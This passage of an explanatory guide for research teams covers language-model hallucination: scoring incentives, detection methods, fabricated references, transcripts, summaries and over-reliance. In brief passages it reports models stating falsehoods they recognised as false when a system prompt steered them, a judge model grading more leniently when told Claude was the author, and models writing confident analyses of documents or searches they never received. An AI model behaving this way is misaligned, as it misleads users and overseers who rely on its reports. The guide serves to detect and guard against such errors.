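The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is close to zero. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining (the stage in which the model learns to fit that text) pushes it towards zero. So if a model used as a classifier mislabels 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. The factor of 2 fits the extreme case where there is nothing to learn, because a classifier can then only guess and mislabels half the statements, while a generator can be wrong almost every time.

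Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. But a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can only get it right if the date was in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear only once to estimate how many never appear at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any training beyond pretraining.

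Models seldom make mistakes about facts that many pages repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. They are more likely to get obscure facts wrong, which in research might include the sample size of a little-cited paper or the year a local cohort study began.

Other errors occur because models repeat misconceptions in their training text, or because a model is poorly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them reliably.

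### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", scoring it the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for answering is:

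expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × penalty

Without a penalty, the expected score is simply *p*, so even a wild guess beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the test's instructions. The expected score then simplifies to:

expected score = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

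| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 20% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher by two points. If a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The comparison illustrates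 the incentive to guess but doesn't prove that test scoring caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

Telling a model not to guess doesn't reliably stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers who rely on such an instruction should therefore test how often the model follows it.

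### Can hallucination be eliminated?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) presents the best-known argument that hallucination cannot be eliminated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, and a calibrated model will hallucinate about arbitrary facts at a rate roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

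The word "hallucinate" has an unusual meaning in this argument. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on it, explains that the framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training text is drawn. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai, Vempala and their colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but no further training. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not rule out such a program, because it no longer imitates its training text, which makes δ large.

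The reply is correct, but a program that declines nearly every question is little use to a researcher. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. A team therefore has to decide how many unanswered questions it will accept in exchange for fewer false answers. This is harder in a long summary than in a one-line answer, because the model must leave out each doubtful claim and keep the rest.

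### Checking claims against sources

The most direct way to detect hallucination is to compare the output with documents:

1. A person or program splits the output into separate claims, such as "the trial enrolled 240 people" and "it lasted 12 weeks".
2. A search finds relevant passages, either in the document the model was summarising or in a wider collection.
3. A person or a second model judges whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither.
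4. Staff read the claims that lack support, and correct or delete them.

This works best for summaries, where the team already has the right source. For claims about the world, the search may return a passage about a similar trial, or the source may be wrong. A claim without support may also be true, with the evidence for it missing from the collection. The last step depends on staff reading the passages (see "Over-reliance: when people stop checking and stop deciding").

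A model may also produce an answer that looks researched when no search took place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models tasks that normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. A team should therefore save the search log and the retrieved passages with the answers.

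### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

If there is no suitable source, a team can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact well, and to make up a different one each time when it hasn't. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) suggests that this method works because models' uncertainty is roughly calibrated.

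Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it was good at detecting confabulations, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes as made-up statements that reflect a lack of knowledge. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Run the same prompt *K* times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
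2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language-inference model decides.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by *K* to get its share, *p*ₖ.
4. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose a team asks when a cohort study began recruiting and gets five answers: "1998", "In 1998", "Recruitment started in 1998", "2001" and "1996". The three answers that mean 1998 form one group, and the other two answers each form their own. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so:

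*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give ln 5, or about 1.61. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the example scores 0.59. A method that compared wording instead of meaning would treat all five answers as different and give a score of 1. The team then flags every answer that scores above a threshold, which it has to set using questions with known answers.

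A long summary contains many claims, so a single score for the whole text is little help in judging any one of them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately. It samples 25 outputs for the same prompt, checks whether each output supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and calculates the entropy across those three groups.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation because every question needs several runs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* avoids the extra runs by training a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single run, but this requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Another shortcut is to score a commercial model's answer using the token probabilities of an open model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that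 this measures the open model's uncertainty, which can differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

The 2024 results came from models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works on current models. The method also raises false alarms when a question has several right answers. If a team asks a model five times to name one trial of exercise for depression, the answers could name five different trials, all correct, and still get the maximum entropy score.

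### When a model repeats the same error

Semantic entropy can miss a false answer because it detects only disagreement between answers. If all five answers in the cohort example were "1996", which is wrong, the entropy would be 0, just as if all five were right. *Reliability Scales Inversely* includes a "blindness test" of semantic entropy and SelfCheck, a related method that checks whether a claim is consistent with the model's other outputs. Both methods use only the model's own output, so they have no outside evidence that could expose a repeated error.

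A model's answers can largely agree and still all be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 tried ten times to count the Ds in its own name and gave two different answers, both wrong. Ten answers divided between two values have an entropy of at most 0.69, or 30% of the maximum for ten answers, so a team that flagged only scores above 50% would have accepted all ten.

Prompts and misconceptions in the training text can also cause a model to repeat the same error. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked when its system prompt steered it that way, even though it identified the claim as false in its reasoning text. The model was not uncertain, so repeated runs might well produce the same falsehood. Researchers could cause a milder version of this problem with a leading prompt, such as one that asks why an intervention failed when it had worked. Setting the temperature to zero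 also makes answers agree, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, 60 with errors that vary from run to run and 40 with the same error every time. Even if a detector that compares runs caught all 60 and raised no false alarms, it would pass 940 answers, of which 40, or about 4%, would be wrong. Rewording the question or asking a different model may expose some of these, but models trained on the same web pages can make the same mistake. The team therefore needs to include answers that the detector passed in its audit sample and check them against outside sources.

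### A second model as judge

A team can also have a second model grade the output. The team gives this model the question, the output and preferably the source. The model grades each claim and quotes the passage it based the grade on. Staff then compare a random sample of these grades with their own.

A judge without the source can only assess whether a claim is plausible. In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, Churchill (2026) describes how a small firm's AI news filter picked up Anthropic's announcement of a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The firm flagged it as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser looked invented. Opening the page showed that the announcement was real. New research findings are especially likely to be misjudged in this way because they are surprising and often more recent than the judge's training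 text.

Language models used as judges can also be too lenient. Kalai and colleagues note that they may accept a confident wrong answer as correct when grading a test. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, including misleading output, and told it that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Its scores were about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when it was told the author was Claude. A team can reduce this small bias by not telling the judge which model wrote the output. Using a judge from a different developer may also help, but it can still make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. The protocol should report how many hallucinations the judge misses and how many correct claims it rejects, measured against human verdicts.

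### Current rates without search

AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as health, law and science. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first when the test launched (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads. It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

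Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, this is about 57% (12 of 21). The same wrong answers make up 12% of all questions, or 13% of the answers that were clearly right or wrong. Researchers who quote a hallucination rate in a protocol have to state which definition they are using.

Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When they don't have the right answer, they nearly always decline or answer only in part. At most 4% of their answers to the whole test can be wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. A team that prefers a gap in its table to a false entry might choose one of them. However, a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next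 lowest rate, at 8%.

Newer models don't always abstain more. On the public part of the test, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 (57 on Artificial Analysis' scale), slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Anthropic published this result before the October update, so the score is not directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 67.

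### Current rates with search

Search gives a model access to facts missing from its training text, but the model can still misread what it finds. In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on. It found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's.

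Aigazine reports lower rates from a later OpenAI test, in which a model with web access graded responses to prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. Compared with OpenAI's earlier figures for that model, the rate of incorrect claims was three quarters lower, but the rate of responses with a major error was 50% higher. Different prompts or grading probably explain these differences, so rates from separate tests don't show whether models are improving.

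Even at an error rate of 0.8%, a literature summary with 100 claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim, if errors are independent.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use, so the test is suitable for comparing models but not for predicting how often a research assistant will be wrong. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI revised some of Astra's results after launch, so a protocol that cites a system card should give the date of the version.

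A model's accuracy on general questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on a specialised literature, where many facts appear in the training data only once or not at all. Before a study starts, the team can write 100 questions from papers in its own field, run them with the search settings it plans to use, and count the right, wrong and declined answers. If no answers are wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Rates of invented references in published papers are covered separately in "Fabricated references, transcripts, summaries and answers".

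## Fabricated references, transcripts, summaries and answers

Invented references are the easiest hallucinations to detect, because researchers can search for a cited work in public databases, which list most academic publications. They have counted invented references across millions of papers this way. They can't use a public database to find invented sentences in transcripts or false answers to participants, so each team has to look for those in its own material.

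### How many references don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research, and from three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references entered these archives in 2025. By August of that year, hallucinated references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

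*Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), reports a separate audit of 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In those seven weeks, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference. That is about 36 papers in 10,000, which is lower than 56.9 because some papers had several.

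Zhao and colleagues estimated that 8,140 hallucinated references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in over three years. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team decided that a reference doesn't exist.

According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the Lancet team used a program to look up each reference's DOI or PubMed number and compare the record with the details in the reference list. Where they didn't match, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. A reference counted as fabricated if no database had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier. The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be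 real works.

Zhao and colleagues started from the title. They searched for each one in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works and helped to correct badly extracted titles, and a search of Google Scholar followed. Some real works still had no match, so the team estimated how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. In simplified form:

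estimated hallucination rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 0.5% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%. This method gives a rate for a whole archive but can't identify which references are invented. The total for 2025 also relies on the trend up to August having continued until December.

The Lancet audit's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the references it checked, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. The audit left out the 23% of references that had no usable identifier, and invented references probably lack one more often than real ones do. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the system missed. The Lancet total is therefore best treated as a minimum.

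Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if real works became harder to match after 2022, for example because authors cited more material that databases hadn't yet indexed. It could also be too low, because it counts only titles that don't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference that a title search would not catch because its title was real and its venue correct, though its authors were entirely wrong.

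Journalists at Nature checked a smaller sample by hand (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). A company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists examined the top 100. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, all the flagged references were genuine, and the journalists could not settle the remaining 13. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across all 7 million or so publications from that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Checking further down the ranking would probably have found more publications with invalid references.

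Invented references are also increasing at computing conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. At the main conference covered by *Testing Our Foundations*, hand-verified cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

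### What the audits show about cause

Neither audit shows that a language model produced any particular reference. The Lancet letter names two other possible sources, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers). CIDRAP describes a pattern that looks like the work of a paper mill, in which 11 papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The sharp rise from mid-2024 fits the time it takes to publish papers written after ChatGPT's release, but paper mills may also have become busier, and the archive may have changed which journals it includes.

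Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence that language models are the cause. Across the subfields of arXiv, estimated use of language models in abstracts correlated with the rate of hallucinated references (0.44), and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references. Fields that use models heavily may differ in other ways, such as how fast they publish. Still, it's hard to think of another cause that would raise the rate in four archives at about the same time.

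In the Lancet audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented. Zhao and colleagues found that inexperienced authors and small teams were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors whose papers cited such works had previously published 62% fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers.

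Fabricated references also distribute credit unfairly. Real researchers named in hallucinated references on arXiv had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were more likely to have male names. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which matches models' preference for prestige when they rank papers. A literature search can therefore be biased even if every reference it returns exists.

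### The PNAS retraction and similar cases

Authors can end up with invented references without asking a model to find literature. In July 2026, PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that its two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. The editors noticed references they couldn't verify, and most of the dozen or so works listed could not be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke a separate journal rule.

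A PubMed number doesn't describe the paper it identifies, so a model without a database connection has to guess which paper it is, even though the task looked clerical. Reference-management software looks the number up in a database.

A co-author can also introduce errors into a correct reference list late in the process. Retraction Watch's *Journal taking 'corrective actions' after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) describes a geography manuscript whose references were right until another author used ChatGPT to insert the citations and reference list, without telling the author who submitted the paper. Topaz began his audit after something similar happened to him. He told CBS News that an AI tool polishing one of his papers had inserted a fake reference, which passed several layers of review before an editor caught it. A team therefore has to check the final version,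 after all use of such tools has ended.

### Newer models invent fewer references

In a 2025 experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health disorders with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI, so fewer than half were both real and correct.

Current models invent far fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some still did. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026, and its papers reflect the tools their authors used months earlier. The rate of fabricated references in new manuscripts may therefore fall, but only if authors use the better models and give them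 access to search.

A tool can fabricate few or no references and still give ones that readers cannot check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* checked the references that five tools gave in answers about a genital operation on children. All 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were verifiable. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up, and only three were fully verifiable.

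### Checking a reference

Software can help check references but can't yet do it alone. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, from wrong DOIs to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
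|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 (3%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 2 (6%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 4 (12%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 9 (27%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 (45%) | 20 (28%) |

The sample is small, but at this rate RefChecker would flag about 30 genuine references in a list of 60 with one fabricated reference. Many of the false alarms come from badly extracted text and gaps in the databases. Asking a language model whether a reference looks real is no better. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that models wrongly flagged far more papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023.

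A person therefore has to finish the work:

1. Resolve the identifier. Open the DOI or PubMed number and see whether it leads to a publication.
2. Match the title, authors, year and journal with the reference. If there is no identifier, search for the exact title, then look in the archive of the journal for that volume and page.
3. Read the part of the source that is supposed to support the claim, and check that it does.
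4. Record who checked each reference and when, and repeat the first two steps on the final version.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. Anyone checking a reference should therefore find the publication itself rather than rely on a search result.

The third step takes longest and matters most. Zhao and colleagues believe that real references attached to claims they don't support, which their audit can't detect, are more common than invented ones. The problem is older than language models. CIDRAP cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that models may also exaggerate a paper's conclusions or transfer a finding from one organism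 to another. A program that only confirms that the paper exists will miss all of these errors.

### What journals, conferences and archives do

Existing safeguards catch only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of the hallucinated references were still there. Publishers have also been slow to correct the record. At the time of the Lancet audit, over 98% of the affected papers had received no correction or retraction.

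Policies are changing, mostly towards checks before publication. The table's arXiv entry comes from The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, its PNAS entry from 李 and 梅, and its ACL entry from Badalova and Mayr. Naddaf and Quill report the others.

| Organisation | Response to invented references |
|---|---|
| arXiv | Threatens a one-year ban for unchecked model output, including invented references |
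| PNAS | Holds authors responsible for checking AI-generated content; has retracted a paper |
| ACL 2026 (conference) | Issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review; final checks found invented references in more than 100 accepted papers |
| ICLR 2026 (conference) | Rejected submissions found to contain them |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws submissions found to contain them |
| Taylor & Francis, Sage | May reject, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected |
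| Wiley | May ask authors to clarify minor problems |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars the authors from resubmitting it |

The last journal is stricter than its publisher, Taylor & Francis. One of its editors rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

Opinions differ on whether published papers with fabricated references should be retracted. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former editors of medical journals argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, which might make authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, says the decision should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz also favours correction when one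 or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings.

Resnik's rule is fairer, because a wrong reference in an introduction may not affect the paper's findings. It also identifies the worst cases, such as systematic reviews, where the cited studies are the data. Resnik and his colleague Mohammad Hosseini argue that inventing references in these reviews amounts to data fabrication. In the Lancet audit, the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. However, someone has to read each paper to apply the rule, and publishers have done little of that so far.

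Invented references also affect the people they name, most of whom probably never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes a journal editor who wrote to tell a scholar about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

### Transcripts

Speech recognition systems that generate text one token at a time can add sentences nobody spoke. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), which tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcribed audio segments contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of these fabrications, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up association. They were more common when speakers paused for longer, so people with aphasia were affected more.

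Those tests date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of a current tool's error rate. The weakness they exposed is still worth testing for, because interviews about illness or grief contain many silences. At a rate of 1%, a one-hour interview divided into 360 ten-second segments would have three or four invented passages.

The usual measure of transcription quality hardly registers them:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

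In a 9,000-word interview, an invented 12-word sentence raises the word error rate by 0.13 percentage points. A tool with a low error rate could therefore still attribute a suicide attempt to someone who never mentioned one. A protocol should report invented passages separately from misheard words, with rates for each group of speakers.

Staff can check transcripts against the audio by listening to 300 random ten-second segments (50 minutes of audio). If they find no invented text, probably fewer than 1% of segments contain any. The segments should come from many participants, since errors are likely to cluster in a few recordings. Staff should also listen to every long pause, all overlapping speech and every passage the team will quote or act on. Comparing the transcript with one from a different developer's tool can show where to listen, because the two tools are less likely to invent the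 same words.

Researchers can't check a transcript against a recording they have already deleted. In many protocols, they promise to delete the audio as soon as the transcript is ready, which protects privacy but removes the only record they could check it against. It would be better to promise to delete the audio by a fixed date, after someone has completed the check.

### Summaries

A summary can be wrong without containing an invented fact. Suppose a paper reports that "among 62 adults with mild depression, those who used the app had lower scores after four weeks", and a model summarises this as "the app reduces depression". The summary omits the number of people, the severity of their illness and the four-week period, and turns a result from one sample into a general claim.

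In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, this would correspond to about 55% of the models' summaries.

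Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, so a model that has improved at other tasks may not have improved at this one. All the models in the study are now well over a year old, so a team should test the one it plans to use.

File uploads to AI assistants can fail without warning, and the assistant may then write a complete-looking analysis anyway (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*). In OpenAI's own tests, its older model o3 answered 86.7% of the time when asked about images that the testers had deleted. A team that summarises hundreds of papers automatically would not notice a few failed uploads.

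The check therefore starts with the software recording how much text reached the model, which staff should compare with the length of the document. The model should quote a passage from the source for each claim, so that a program can search the document for it. For a random sample of summaries, a person then compares five details with the original: who took part, how many there were, what they were compared with, how long the study lasted and how certain the authors were. Missing limitations count as errors, as do false statements.

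### Quotations from interviews

Researchers who use a model to code interviews often ask it for themes and illustrative quotations. The model may correct a speaker's grammar, merge two people's remarks or invent a sentence that fits the theme. Readers take quotation marks to guarantee exact wording, and participants may recognise themselves in quotations containing words they never used.

This is the cheapest of the checks, because a program can search for every quotation in the data:

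1. Ask the model to give the participant's number and the line of the transcript with each quotation.
2. Remove differences in capital letters, spacing and punctuation from both texts, and split any quotation that contains an ellipsis.
3. Search for the exact words in that participant's transcript. If they are missing, search the other transcripts to see whether the model named the wrong person.
4. Delete or correct every quotation without a match, and report how many there were.
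5. Read the surrounding lines of those that match.

The last step is necessary because a quotation can match the transcript exactly and still mislead. If a patient said, "I'd never say the nurses were rude, just rushed", a search for "the nurses were rude" would find a match. The transcript may also be wrong, so before publication someone should listen to the recording of each quotation in the paper.

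The search does not find remarks the model left out. A theme can rest on four accurate quotations even if a dozen participants said the opposite. To detect such omissions, a person has to code a random sample of the interviews without seeing the model's themes.

### Answers to participants

Some teams let a chatbot answer questions about a study while people decide whether to take part. A false answer can undermine consent. Suppose participants can withdraw their data until two weeks after the interview, when the team removes the names. A woman considering the study asks whether she can withdraw her data later, and the chatbot replies that she can at any time. She agrees to take part, relying on that answer, but the team won't be able to identify her data once the names are removed.

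Most studies allow withdrawal at any time, so a chatbot that wasn't given the current information sheet could easily give that typical answer. If that answer is wrong for their study, participants can't easily tell, because they asked in order to find out.

Before enrolment, the team should test the model with three kinds of question. Some have answers in the approved information sheet. Others concern details the sheet doesn't mention, such as parking or a rare drug interaction, and the model should refer the person to staff. The rest contain a false assumption, such as "Since the scan has no risks, can I bring my baby?" The team runs each question several times, in every language of the study, and two people compare the replies with the protocol. If 200 participants ask five questions each, even a false-answer rate of 1% would produce about ten false answers. The team would need 300 test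 replies without an error to rule out a higher rate.

The safer design is a chatbot that selects passages from the approved sheet and displays them unchanged. It can show the wrong passage, but it can't make a promise that isn't in the sheet, and the committee can read everything it might show. It refers questions with no matching passage to a named member of staff. If the model writes its own replies, the team should keep them all, review them before the participant's first visit and correct any false answer directly with the person who received it. If the false answer concerned risks, payment or withdrawal, the team should ask that person again whether they want to take part.

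### Checking the protocol itself

Researchers also use models to write protocols, so the protocol a committee reviews can itself contain fabrications. These are most likely to matter where a reference justifies a decision. An invented trial might be cited as evidence that a drug dose is safe, that a questionnaire works with teenagers, or that the effect will be as large as the team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

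Checking a few references at random will usually miss invented ones. If two of a protocol's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 24% chance of finding at least one. With ten, the chance is 44%, and with 20 it is 76%. The team can look up all 40 identifiers before submission, and the committee can require a signed statement that someone has done so. Reviewers can then focus on checking whether the few references that support the risks, the sample size and the choice of measures say what the protocol claims.

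Published accuracy figures often come from older models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of these publications tested models at least a year old. An accuracy figure cited in a study protocol is therefore probably for a different model from the one the study will use. The newer model may well be better, but the reviewer should ask which version produced the figure and request results from the version the study will use.

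If a reviewer finds an invented reference, the team should first find out how it got there. A formatting tool may have corrupted a real reference, as in the geography paper, in which case the team can supply the right one. If nobody can produce a source, the committee should treat the dose, sample size or questionnaire that relied on it as unjustified until the team provides real evidence. In both cases, the team should recheck the whole reference list and any other text the same tool produced, including the information sheet for participants.

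## Over-reliance: when people stop checking and stop deciding

Almost every check described so far ends with a person reading something, such as a transcript, a label or a chatbot's reply. If that person approves everything without scrutiny, errors can get through even though the protocol includes a check. Researchers can also over-rely on a model by letting its output settle questions they never consider themselves.

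### Errors and unmade decisions

Suppose a team asks a coding agent to analyse a survey of 2,000 patients, and the agent drops the 140 people who left the income question blank. A colleague who counts the rows could catch a bug that dropped 410 people instead, but couldn't tell from the count whether dropping the 140 was a good choice. Poorer patients may leave the question blank more often, so the results may describe a richer group than the one the team recruited. Dropping them could still be the right choice, but someone on the team should have made it.

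Researchers who don't check a model's output let errors through. If they leave decisions to the model, they can produce a study that has no errors but whose question, exclusions, analysis and interpretation nobody chose. The two researchers who wrote the retracted PNAS commentary failed to check their references, but they did not hand over any important decision.

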